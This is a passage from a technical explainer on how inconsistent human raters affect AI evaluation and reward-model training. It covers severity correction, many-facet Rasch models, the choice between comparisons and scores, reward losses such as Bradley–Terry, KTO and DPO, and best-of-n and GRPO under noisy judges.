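$$1 + \frac{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}{\sigma_b^2}$$

items. Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of raters' offsets, $\sigma_t^2$ the variance of true quality and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the remaining errors. For the NeurIPS figures this is 1 + (1.28 + 1.27) / 0.24, or 11.6, so each reviewer would need at least 12 papers. They had about four. With four papers each, subtracting averages would reduce the squared correlation between a single score and a paper's quality from 0.46 to 0.38.

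This fits what happened at another machine-learning conference, ICML 2012. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) quotes the conference's program chair, John Langford: "We experimented with reviewer normalization and generally found it significantly harmful." Langford said this was because each reviewer had few papers, and the quality of those papers varied much more than the reviewers' severity did.

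Standardising a few scores per rater can still help if the raters differ enough. In *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review*, Ding, Kamath and colleagues (2022) simulated 100 reviewers who each scored three randomly assigned papers. Standardising brought the ranking closer to the true one, but the reviewers differed greatly in how widely they spread their scores. About four in ten had less than half the average spread, and about one in seven had more than twice the average. The ranking improved several times as much when the researchers assumed they already knew each reviewer's offset and spread, for example from earlier conferences.

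A partial correction is safer when each rater has given only a few scores. NeurIPS has used a model that makes partial corrections since at least 2002, according to *reviewer calibration for nips* (2014), and shows decision-makers both the original and the corrected scores. The model estimates each reviewer's offset but pulls uncertain estimates towards zero. If a reviewer's four scores average one point below the conference's mean, and nothing else is known about the papers, the best estimate using the 2014 variances is that the reviewer is 0.27 points too severe. The rest of the gap is more likely to come from the papers or from the reviewer's opinions of them.

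Even perfect knowledge of the offsets would have made three NeurIPS reviews only as reliable as about three and a half uncorrected ones, because differences of opinion caused far more disagreement than differences in severity did. Offsets can matter more in other tasks. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) applied the same model to people's judgements of how good reviews were. The variance of offsets was about 0.45 times the variance of quality for most groups of evaluators and 0.78 times for papers' authors, compared with 0.19 times in the NeurIPS paper scores.

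### Estimating severity and quality together

We can tell a severe rater from one who received bad answers only if we know how other raters scored the same answers. Suppose Dev gave lower scores than Clara, but they rated different answers. We then have both score the same ten additional answers. If Clara's scores on these average 6 and Dev's average 3, Dev is the harsher rater, and we can adjust the scores for answers that only one of them saw. If both average 4.5, the answers Dev rated earlier were probably worse.

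Item response theory, a family of statistical models developed for exams, extends this reasoning to many raters and items at once. The best-known version for raters is the many-facet Rasch model:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log odds that a rater gives a score of $k$ rather than $k-1$. On the right, $\theta_n$ is the quality of answer $n$, $\delta_i$ is how hard it is to score well on criterion $i$ (such as accuracy), $\alpha_j$ is the severity of rater $j$, and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of the step from $k-1$ to $k$.

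Suppose an answer has a quality of 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0 and the step from 4 to 5 has a difficulty of 0.5. A rater with a severity of 0 who is choosing between 4 and 5 has log odds of 0.5 of giving a 5, which is a probability of about 62%. For a rater with a severity of 1, the log odds are −0.5 and the probability is about 38%. A computer searches for the qualities, difficulties and severities that together best fit all the scores. The steps don't have to be equal, and in some versions each rater has their own steps, to allow for raters who avoid the ends of the scale.

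Raters have to score some of the same answers because the model's predictions depend only on the difference between an answer's quality and a rater's severity. If one group of raters scores half the answers and a second group scores the other half, the data can't show which half is better. Adding 1 to the quality of every answer in the first half and 1 to the severity of every rater in the first group would leave the predicted scores unchanged. *Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, Kenna and colleagues, 2017) treats raters and items as a network, with a link wherever a rater has scored an item. Not every pair of raters needs to share items. If Clara and Ana have scored some of the same answers, and Ana and Dev have scored others in common, Clara and Dev can be compared through Ana. But a long chain of raters with few shared answers gives imprecise estimates.

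The same methods work for categorical labels, where a more severe rater has a stricter cut-off. In *Using Item Response Theory to Aggregate Music Annotation Results of Multiple Annotators* (Nakano and Goto, 2024), six music experts decided which of 81 tags, such as "Pop", applied to various songs. The experts worked in two groups of three with no songs in common, so the researchers had to fit each group separately, which gave them 162 cases in which to compare models. In 109 of these, a model with a personal cut-off for each expert predicted labels better than one that treated the experts as identical. A more detailed model, which also estimated how sharply each expert distinguished songs near their cut-off, did worse than the identical-experts model in 109 cases, probably because 60 songs were too few to estimate so much about each person.

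Correcting scores this way could change which AI model appears best. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed an OpenAI dataset in which 15 raters scored summaries of news articles from 19 sources, including human writers and various AI models. By average score, T5 was the best AI model. After the researchers adjusted for raters' severity and their use of middle scores, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human writers.

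The new ranking needs confirmation. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article, so each source should have had a similar mix of lenient and severe raters, and adjusting for severity should have changed little. The researchers also fitted a separate model for each source, and these models may not have the same zero point, so comparing their quality estimates is risky. The researchers tried to include the sources in a single model but couldn't estimate it, and they describe the work as a proof of concept.

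Models that treat scores as ordered steps can also detect smaller differences between systems. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, simulated ratings of two text-generating systems and compared an analysis that assumed equal steps between scores with one that allowed unequal steps. Both analyses allowed for differences between raters. The one that allowed unequal steps detected a difference with 50 texts per system about as well as the other did with 100. The simulated ratings came from a model with unequal steps, which favoured that analysis, so its advantage with real ratings may be smaller.

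Rasch models can also show that a scale has too many points. Each step up the scale should be harder to reach than the one before. If the steps are out of order, at least one score is never the most likely choice, however good or bad the item is. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) found steps out of order when nine AI models used five-point scales to rate hate speech. This happened on a question about violence even though the models agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76. People had trouble with some of the scales too, and the original survey's creators had reduced its question about genocide from five possible answers to two.

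Common versions of these models treat a rater's severity as the same for every item and assume that quality follows a bell curve, according to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026). Ana is especially strict about medical mistakes, so a single figure for her severity would be too low for medical answers and too high for others. Researchers can look for such problems by comparing the scores a model predicts with the actual ones, as *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) did for human and AI raters of summaries.

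### When nobody knows how raters distort the scale

Real raters may distort a scale in ways that no offset or spread can describe. One rater's 2 might mean the same as another's 1, while the first rater's 3 means the same as the second's 9. A common response is to keep only the order in which each rater placed the items. Wang and Shah proved that this discards useful information.

The only assumption is that each rater gives better items higher scores. In the simplest case, two raters each score one of two answers, assigned by coin toss. Neither rater sees both answers, so there are no rankings to use, and anyone who ignores the scores has only a 50% chance of picking the better answer.

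Picking the answer with the higher score may be no better than guessing. Suppose Clara and Dev each score one of two answers, assigned at random. Clara would give the better answer a 7 and the worse one a 5, while Dev would give them a 3 and a 2. The answer Clara scores always gets the higher score, but it is the better one only half the time.

No fixed rule can guarantee more than 50% accuracy. Any rule other than "pick the higher score" must sometimes pick the lower one, for example when Clara gives a 6 and Dev gives a 4. But if both of them would give the better answer a 6 and the worse one a 4, that rule is wrong whenever Clara gets the better answer, which happens half the time.

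Wang and Shah's solution is to pick the higher-scoring answer with a probability that grows with the gap between the scores. If the gap is $d$, one suitable probability is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d}{1+d}\right)$$

For Clara and Dev it gives these results:

| Who scores the better answer | Clara's score | Dev's score | Gap | Chance of picking the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 7 | 2 | 5 | 92% |
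| Dev | 5 | 3 | 2 | 17% |

The average is 54%. The method works because the gap is always larger when the higher score belongs to the better answer. Here the gaps are 5 and 2, and they differ by 3 because Clara scores the better answer 2 points higher than the other and Dev scores it 1 point higher. Both amounts are positive as long as each rater scores better answers higher, so the chance of success is always above 50%, whatever the distortion.

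The randomness works much as it does in a puzzle that the mathematician Thomas Cover solved. Two envelopes contain different numbers, and a player opens one at random and guesses whether it holds the larger number. The player can draw a random number and guess "larger" if the number in the open envelope exceeds it. If the random number falls between the two hidden numbers, the guess is always right, and otherwise it is right half the time.

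If each person scores only one of two items, comparing the items' average or median scores isn't guaranteed to beat guessing, however many people take part. One extremely lenient rater can decide which item has the higher average. Wang and Shah instead pair each score for one item with a score for the other, apply the random rule to every pair and take a majority vote.

They also extended the result to longer lists, assuming that each rater scores two items and that every true order is equally likely at the start. Their method begins with an order that fits all the raters' rankings. Where two neighbouring items could swap places without contradicting any ranking, the method uses the random rule to decide whether to swap them. It is more likely to recover the whole order correctly than any method that uses only the rankings.

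The guaranteed gain can be tiny. If Clara's scores were all 100 points higher, the gaps would be 105 and 102, and the chance of success would fall from 54% to 50.007%. The random rule also wastes information when raters are consistent. In one of Wang and Shah's simulations, it was right about 55% of the time when one rater was too lenient. When both raters scored perfectly, it was right about 62% of the time, while picking the higher score would have been right every time.

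*Least Square Calibration for Peer Review* (2021) presents a method that uses whatever is already known about the shape of raters' distortions. The method assumes more than nothing but less than a fixed offset, and its results improve when more is known about the distortions.

Wang and Shah exclude quick crowdsourced tasks from their argument, because hurried workers' scores may not match their own rankings. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators often showed the same mismatch. The theorem also doesn't show that developers should collect scores instead of comparisons. In the two-answer case, neither rater saw both answers. If Clara could read both, and always preferred the better one as the theorem assumes, she could say which was better.

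## What does a reward model learn from inconsistent scores?

Developers usually pool all the raters' judgements and train one reward model on them, ignoring who gave which. The model has to fit both Ana's and Ben's scores with a single number for each answer. That number depends on the raters and on the loss, a formula that measures how badly the model's outputs fit the judgements. Training adjusts the model to make the loss as small as possible.

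### What each loss assumes

A reward model is typically a language model with an extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of a response into one number, $r$ (Ji, Wu and colleagues, *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment*, 2025). Several losses use the function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, which turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.50 for 0, 0.73 for 1 and 0.95 for 3.

| Judgement | Loss | Assumption about raters |
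|---|---|---|
| Score $s$ | $(r - s)^2$ | Steps are equal, and a 4 means the same from everyone |
| Score or class $k$ on an ordered scale | $-\log[\sigma(c_k - r) - \sigma(c_{k-1} - r)]$ | Steps can differ in size, but everyone has the same cut-offs $c$ |
| Good or bad | $-\log\sigma(r - c)$ if good, $-\log\sigma(c - r)$ if bad | Everyone has the same single cut-off |
| A preferred to B | $-\log\sigma(r_A - r_B)$ | Everyone has the same underlying preferences, with random slips |

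Training with squared error moves a reward model's prediction towards the average score. If six raters give answer B a 2 and four give it a 4, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 2.8.

An ordinal loss places cut-offs along the line of possible rewards. If the reward $r$ is 1 and the cut-offs on either side of a 5 are 0 and 2, the probability of a 5 is $\sigma(1) - \sigma(-1)$, or 0.46. Training moves the cut-offs as well as the rewards, so the step from 6 to 7 can be larger than the step from 3 to 4. But both raters share the same cut-offs, so a severe rater's 4 counts as evidence of a worse answer than a lenient rater's 5. A good/bad label is an ordinal scale with one cut-off, so it has the same problem.

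The Bradley–Terry loss, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding 10 to both doesn't change the loss, so the rewards have no fixed zero. If 73% of raters prefer response A to response B, the loss is lowest when A's reward is about 1 higher than B's. If 60% prefer A, the best gap is about 0.4. Disagreement between raters therefore shrinks the gap, but A still gets the higher reward as long as most raters prefer it. If everyone prefers A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

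Two methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly. Let $h$ be the logarithm of how many times likelier the policy has become to give a response than the model it started from. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts a multiple of $h$, $\beta h$, in place of the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), introduced in 2024, needs only good/bad labels. Apart from optional weights, its loss is

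$$1 - \sigma(\beta(h - z)) \text{ if good}, \qquad 1 - \sigma(\beta(z - h)) \text{ if bad}$$

Here $z$ estimates how far the policy has moved from its starting point overall. KTO has no logarithm around $\sigma$, so labels that strongly contradict the policy have little effect on it. Suppose a rater marks an answer as good although $\beta(h - z)$ is −4, which means the policy has learned to avoid it. With the logarithm, this label would pull on the policy with a strength of 0.98, compared with 0.02 in KTO. The weaker pull helps if the rater made a mistake, but not if the policy is wrong.

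### When two raters split a pair

Suppose a large panel would give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4. A severe rater takes a point off everything, and a lenient rater adds one. The scores depend on who reads what:

| Who scores A | Who scores B | Score for A | Score for B | Apparent order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe rater | Lenient rater | 4 | 5 | B is better |
| Severe rater | Severe rater | 4 | 3 | A is better |
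| Lenient rater | Lenient rater | 6 | 5 | A is better |
| Lenient rater | Severe rater | 6 | 3 | A is much better |

If the first row is the training data, a model that gives the correct rewards, 5 and 4, has a squared error of 1 on each answer. A model that gives 4 and 5 has no error, so training favours the wrong order.

If one person scores both answers, A stays a point ahead whether that person is strict or lenient. A model trained on those two scores with squared error would learn the right order, but not the right absolute scores.

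Some developers collect scores and then turn them into pairs. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) points out that pairing is then a choice about the algorithm, not a property of the feedback. Pairing can't correct the error in the first row of the table. If one rater gives A a 4 and another gives B a 5, the scores become "B preferred to A", and training with the Bradley–Terry loss teaches the model the same mistake.

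### When offsets average out

The first and last rows of the table are equally likely if a developer assigns raters by coin toss. Their average gives A a 5 and B a 4, which is correct. A reward model can average scores in a similar way across a large dataset, even if only one person scores each answer, because it learns from many similar answers. If a rater's severity is unrelated to the text, the model can't predict it, and the offsets act as noise.

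The accuracy of an average score depends on the number of raters as well as the number of scores. Suppose raters' offsets have a standard deviation of 1 point, and so do all other errors. If 100 different people each score one of 100 similar medical answers, the average score will typically be off by 0.14 points. If two people score 50 answers each, it will typically be off by 0.71 points, because only two offsets go into the average.

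Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, deliberately added errors to training labels to see how much noise a reward model can tolerate. Each label compared two responses on a seven-level scale, from one being much better to the other being much better. The researchers either moved labels one level up or down at random or replaced them with random labels. They then tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses, each with one response known to be better.

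| Share of labels changed | Accuracy, labels moved one level | Accuracy, labels replaced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Even with half the labels replaced, the model chose correctly about three times out of four. Moving every label by one level did no visible harm, but a one-level move can only turn "slightly better" into "equal" or "better", never into a preference for the other response. Each label moved up or down independently, so this noise resembles occasion noise more than the effect of a severe rater, although the researchers call it "systematic".

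Rater offsets bias the model when raters' severity is correlated with the kind of text they score. Suppose severe raters, with an offset of −1, score 80% of the medical answers, and lenient raters, with an offset of +1, score the rest. For cookery answers, the shares are reversed. Medical answers then lose 0.6 points on average and cookery answers gain 0.6. The model learns that medical answers are 1.2 points worse than equally good cookery answers. More data of the same kind makes this estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

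This may do little harm if the developer only compares medical answers with other answers to the same question, since they all lose the same 0.6 points. It matters more if the developer uses every answer that scores at least 5 for further training. The developer would then discard a medical answer that deserves 5.5 because it gets 4.9, and keep a cookery answer that deserves 4.5 because it gets 5.1.

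The bias can also change how the model ranks answers to the same question. Someone who asks why they are always tired might get one answer about sleeping habits and another about anaemia. If severe raters scored most texts with medical content, the model may favour the answer about sleep even when the one about anaemia is better.

Changes in a rater over time could have the same effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether shifts in a rater's state during annotation distort preference labels and persist in the reward model. If raters grew stricter as they tired, and the hardest questions always came last, the model would learn to score answers to hard questions too low.

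### Why comparisons became the standard

Comparisons became popular before researchers had tested carefully whether they train better models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs from people's judgements of video clips. People saw two clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which showed better behaviour. The researchers say they chose comparisons mainly because people gave them much more consistently than scores, but they report no figures for this.

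They also tested the two formats as training data, with a computer in place of the human rater. In one version, the computer compared clips by their true reward. In the other, it gave each clip's total reward as a score, and the researchers fitted the reward model to these scores by squared error. Comparisons worked much better for the robots. The researchers thought this was because rewards varied greatly in size, which makes the scores hard to fit by squared error. For Atari, they reduced each reward to little more than its sign, which avoids this problem. The two formats performed differently on individual Atari games, but neither was consistently better.

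The test showed that squared error can fail if the scores have an awkward range, even when they are perfectly consistent, as the computer's were. A scale from 1 to 7 is much less likely to cause this problem, because no score can be far from the rest. The test provided no evidence about human inconsistency, because a computer gave the scores.

Christiano and colleagues also changed the Bradley–Terry loss to allow for careless raters by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time. Suppose someone picks the worse of two clips whose rewards differ by 6. The ordinary loss for this mistake is 6.0, because the model assigns that choice a probability near zero. With the 10% assumption, the loss is about 3, so one slip on an obvious pair distorts the rewards less.

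On many of the Atari games, training on people's comparisons worked about as well as training on 40% fewer comparisons generated by the computer. The researchers list inconsistency between contractors as one possible reason, along with errors and an uneven pace of work.

The idea that comparisons are easier for people is still common. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes it as an assumption behind the wide use of comparisons.

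### Ratings and rankings that disagree

Bansal and colleagues collected scores and comparisons for the same chatbot responses in 2023 and found that the two often implied different preferences. They called this the "feedback inconsistency problem" and put the mismatch at about 60%, for people as well as for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model. However, this counts a tie in one format and a preference in the other as a contradiction. Their full results allow a finer division:

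| Scores and comparisons | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Gave a tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Favoured opposite responses | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the mismatch comes from ties. Two responses can both deserve a 5 while one is still slightly better, so a tie in the scores and a stated preference can both be right. But among human-judged pairs with a clear preference in both formats, the two preferences were opposite about a third of the time.

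Some of these reversals are probably the usual noise. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between one person's comparisons and the majority of three others', giving half a point when only one side called a tie. With ties counted the same way, agreement between the scores and comparisons in the table is 63.1%. The two calculations differ somewhat, but changing the format seems to have caused no more disagreement than changing the person.

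The researchers then trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons. They had too few human labels, so all the training labels came from GPT-3.5-Turbo. For each of 553 new instructions, a small chatbot, Alpaca-7B, wrote 64 responses, and the researchers took the one that each reward model ranked highest. Judges compared these responses with those of a stronger OpenAI model, DaVinci-003.

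When people judged by comparing, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time with a random response, 39.2% with the score-trained model's pick and 45.1% with the comparison-trained model's pick. When people judged by giving scores, the advantage of comparisons disappeared:

| How people judged the picks | Gain from the score-trained model | Gain from the comparison-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
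| By scoring | about 5 points | about 4 points |

The pattern was similar when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge. Bansal and colleagues concluded that each way of judging favours the model trained on the same kind of data. This is plausible if people attend to different things in the two formats. In one of their examples, people who compared two responses preferred the denser one, while people who scored it marked it down for being dense.

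But the evidence for a real difference is not strong. With 553 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the lead of 5.9 points under comparison is only about twice its own standard error, and the gap of about 1 point under scoring could easily be chance. The training labels also differed in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged every pair of responses twice, once in each order. The researchers counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed, and dropped all ties from the training data. This removed many doubtful comparisons, but the scores had no such check. The comparisons cost $600 to collect, and the scores $150.

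### NVIDIA's head-to-head test

In a later experiment, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) used human judgements from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 project that covered the same responses in both formats. The annotators had scored each response and said which of the two responses to each prompt was better, and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both responses.

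Raw agreement on these preferences was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.49. The researchers filtered the preferences much as they had filtered the scores, and also removed the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero. With so many disagreements left out, kappa rose to 0.88.

The reward models all started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and were tested on RewardBench. One version of the Bradley–Terry loss gave a "much better" judgment three times the weight of a "slightly better" one.

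| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores, squared error | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Scores first, then pairs made from those scores | 92.9 |
| Scores first, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |

Scores and comparisons did about equally well as long as the loss used the strength of the preferences. Wang and colleagues concluded that the format matters less than using all the information in the judgements. The gap between 93.0 and 92.7 is too small to show which is better. Even the larger gaps may be unreliable, because for each model the researchers reported whichever of several saved versions did best on RewardBench itself.

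Training on scores first and then on comparisons gave the best result in the table. Turning the scores into pairs and training on them again gave no improvement, so the stated preferences must have contained information that the scores did not. In 45.5% of cases where two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them.

Stated preferences also did better when the researchers used DPO to train a chatbot directly. On AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares responses with another model's, the chatbot reached 40.4 with stated preferences and 32.6 with pairs made from scores. On Arena Hard, which also uses comparisons, it reached 52.8 and 47.7, both below the original chatbot's 55.7. On MT-Bench, in which the judge gives scores from 1 to 10, the results were almost identical, at 8.66 and 8.61. Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern, but MT-Bench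 has only 160 prompts and may simply be less sensitive.

Scores worked as well as comparisons in this experiment because they shared much of what makes comparisons reliable. The same annotators scored both responses to a prompt, so their offsets applied to both, and the researchers averaged and filtered the scores. The experiment doesn't show what happens when different people score the two responses.

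Removing inconsistent judgements seemed to help somewhat. When the researchers put back the pairs with widely differing preferences, their RewardBench score fell from 93.7 to 92.7, and it fell to 92.3 when they also used all the annotations instead of the three most similar. But RewardBench mostly tests pairs with a clear answer, and a model trained only on cases that people agree about may do worse on the others. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that reward models' outputs match human judgements much less closely where annotators disagree, for scores as well as preferences, and suggests that the cause is training mainly on examples where they agree. That may be part of the cause, but the average of a few conflicting opinions is also harder for any model to predict.

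### Learning the size of each step

Counting a "much better" label three times as heavily as a "slightly better" one is a guess. Afsharrad and colleagues instead applied the ordinal loss to the difference between two rewards and learned the cut-offs between "equal", "slightly better", "better" and "much better" during training.

They compared this method with three that set the values by hand, using three base models and two NVIDIA datasets, which gave six cases. The most successful version placed its cut-offs symmetrically around zero. It had the best RewardBench average in three cases, by 0.2 to 4.1 points, and trailed the best hand-set method by 0.7 to 3.9 points in the other three. When the researchers tested the effect of noise by moving more and more labels by one level, accuracy varied by almost 4 points with no clear pattern, so differences of this size may be partly chance. On a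 second benchmark, RM-Bench, the method came first in four of the six cases.

Learned cut-offs predicted the strength of a preference better than cut-offs fitted to finished reward models. On 448 new pairs, the model with learned cut-offs predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the best model with cut-offs fitted afterwards.

The researchers also report that their model made much smaller mistakes. When it gave the worse response a higher reward, the gap averaged 0.5, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. These numbers may not be on the same scale, because a Bradley–Terry model can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its rewards, while the ordinal method includes a penalty that keeps the cut-offs small. A fair comparison would divide each gap by the typical difference between that model's rewards.

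*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single reward with a probability for each rating on an ordered scale. The chance that one response beats another is the sum of the probabilities of all combinations in which the first has the higher rating. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which the distribution always has the same shape.

A reward model that predicts a probability for each score can preserve disagreements that averaging removes. A model trained with squared error learns a reward of 2.8 for answer B, which six raters scored 2 and four scored 4. A model that predicts probabilities could learn a 60% chance of a 2 and a 40% chance of a 4. It would then predict that B beats an answer everyone scores 3 40% of the time.

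However, the model learns its probabilities from comparisons, not from how many people chose each score. The researchers show that training pushes the preferred response towards the highest rating and the other towards the lowest, so two peaks in the result need not correspond to two groups of raters. They also tried adding labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to tie the ratings to a fixed level of quality. The average over four benchmarks changed by less than 1 point at every model size. This is unsurprising, because those benchmarks mainly test which response is better, while the labels mainly add information about how good each response is.

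### A separate scale for each rater

An ordinal or probabilistic model still treats a severe rater and a lenient one alike. Correcting for severity requires a record of who gave each judgement. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, used PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100 and each person has a lasting identifier. The method leaves the reward model as it is and predicts each person's scores from its output:

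$$\text{score} = \alpha_j r + \beta_j$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is rater $j$'s spread and $\beta_j$ reflects their offset. The method pulls uncertain estimates towards the average for all raters, as NeurIPS does with its reviewers.

For 1,394 raters, the method reduced the typical error in predicting new scores from 25.5 to 23.3 points, or 8.6%. Correcting only the offsets reduced it by 7.5%, and correcting only the spreads by 0.7%. Raj found that the method needs about five scores per rater, and that with about three it does worse than no personal correction. Fitting each rater separately, without pulling the estimates together, needs about 20 scores per rater just to do as well as no personal correction.

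The correction removed about 16% of the squared error. These estimates of raters' offset and spread don't account for the other 84%, which includes the reward model's own mistakes, differences of opinion and occasion noise. For any rater with a positive spread, the correction keeps the rewards in the same order, so it can't change which of two responses the model predicts that person will prefer. The model predicted 68.3% of preferences correctly both before and after the correction.

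The method doesn't always help. Raj also tried it on NVIDIA's coherence scores, grouped by prompt instead of by rater, and the errors more than doubled for two of four base models. On PRISM it helped about 72% of raters and hurt the other 28%. Raters who gave few scores or have unusual habits are the most likely to be hurt, because the method moves them towards everyone else.

Comparisons cancel offsets, but raters can still differ in what they like. *BA-DPO* (2026) adds to the reward a term for a feature that the developer considers a source of bias, such as response length, with a separate coefficient for each annotator. Suppose Ana tends to choose the longer answer regardless of its content. The term accounts for this habit during training, and the developer then discards the term, so the policy should not learn to write longer answers because of her habit. But the developer has to decide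 in advance that Ana's preference for length is a bias. If she prefers longer answers because they explain more, the method removes a real preference.

Giving unreliable raters less weight is simpler than such modelling, but it can discount good judgements along with bad ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that annotators' demographic and psychological traits barely predicted how inconsistent they were in PRISM and in a set of harm ratings. Inconsistency depended on the combination of person and subject. Someone who rates answers about politics erratically may rate answers about medicine consistently, and a single low weight for that person would discount both sets of ratings.

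## What happens when a model is optimised against noisy scores?

Optimising a model against a score favours the responses that score highest. A response can score highest because it is good or because the judge made a mistake in its favour, and a developer who searches harder for high scores finds more good responses and more mistakes.

### Choosing the best of several responses

In best-of-*n* sampling, the developer takes *n* responses to a prompt and keeps the one that a judge or reward model scores highest. Bansal and colleagues used 64 responses.

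Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. Let $\sigma_s$ be the standard deviation of the scores and $\sigma_t$ that of true quality. The best of *n* scores is on average $m\sigma_s$ above the mean, where $m$ is the expected largest of *n* draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.77 for 16 responses. Part of this lead is luck. With a reliability of $\rho$, a response that scores one point above the mean is on average only $\rho$ points better than the others. Since $\sigma_s = \sigma_t/\sqrt{\rho}$, the expected true gain is

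$$\rho \, m \, \sigma_s = \sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma_t\, m$$

The same assumptions determine how often the judge puts two random responses in the right order, a link that *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses to connect a reward model's accuracy with what a policy gains from it. For the best of 16 responses, in standard deviations of true quality:

| Reliability | Pairs in the right order | Gain according to the scores | True gain |
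|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 0.8 | 85% | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| 0.4 | 72% | 2.79 | 1.12 |

The improvement looks largest when measured by the noisiest judge's scores, but it is actually the smallest. The response this judge picks is still much better than average, but a developer would have to let it choose from nearly 100 responses to gain as much as a judge with a reliability of 0.8 provides by choosing from 16.

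### When more searching makes things worse

In this model, noise makes a search less efficient, but searching for longer never does harm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) derived this result, but its experiments contradicted it. As optimisation continued, the reward used to represent true quality rose and then fell, so the errors could not all have been independent and bell-shaped.

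Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found the same pattern when a small Llama model answered school mathematics questions. As the number of responses per question grew, the accuracy of the highest-scoring response peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% with 512 responses. On a set of harder reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The researchers attribute this to the reward model sometimes scoring responses far too high when they are unlike those it was trained on. When they subtracted a penalty for such responses from the score, accuracy on the mathematics questions peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 responses.

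The outcome depends on how common very large errors are. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out what happens as the number of responses grows, assuming that true quality has an upper limit:

| Errors in the scores | True quality of the chosen response |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | Keeps rising |
| Laplace distribution, with more large errors | Rises, then levels off |
| Heavy tails, with very large errors fairly common | Rises, then falls back to average |
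| Bell curve, but wider for bad responses | Can fall below average |

The last case can occur even if the judge is usually right. Suppose half the responses are good, with a true quality of +1, and half are bad, with a true quality of −1. The judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on good responses and 2 on bad ones. The judge prefers a good response to a bad one 83% of the time. But 2.3% of bad responses score above 3, compared with 0.003% of good ones, so if a search finds a response that scores above 3, that response is almost certainly bad.

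Such failures may be uncommon. In public data on several subjects, Gui and colleagues found declines only in code generation, though this data had just 32 responses per prompt. They also tested four reward models on mathematics questions with up to 256 responses, and found no clear decline when the models were given both the question and the answer. When one model was given only the answers, accuracy peaked at four responses and was 6 percentage points lower at 256.

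### What cancels within a group

Best-of-*n* uses only the order of the scores, so the offset and spread of a judge who scores every response to a prompt make no difference. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, also cancels them. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and each response gets an advantage, which is its reward standardised within the group:

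$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a lenient judge gives four responses 3, 5, 5 and 7, while a severe judge who uses half as much of the scale gives them 1, 2, 2 and 3. Both sets of scores produce advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41.

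Correcting a judge's offset or spread before GRPO is therefore pointless. When El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) tried to correct rewards for known error rates in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, the normalisation undid their correction.

But offsets don't cancel if different raters score different responses in the group. A narrow spread can also lose information if the form accepts only whole numbers. A judge who thinks two responses deserve 3.8 and 4.2 gives both a 4, and no later calculation can recover the difference. If all the responses get the same score, every advantage is zero. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that AI judges whose scores bunch together add nothing to the ranking within a group.

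Errors on individual responses remain. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculated how often GRPO pushes in the right direction for a response that is one standard deviation better or worse than its group. With independent, bell-shaped errors and $G$ responses, the probability is

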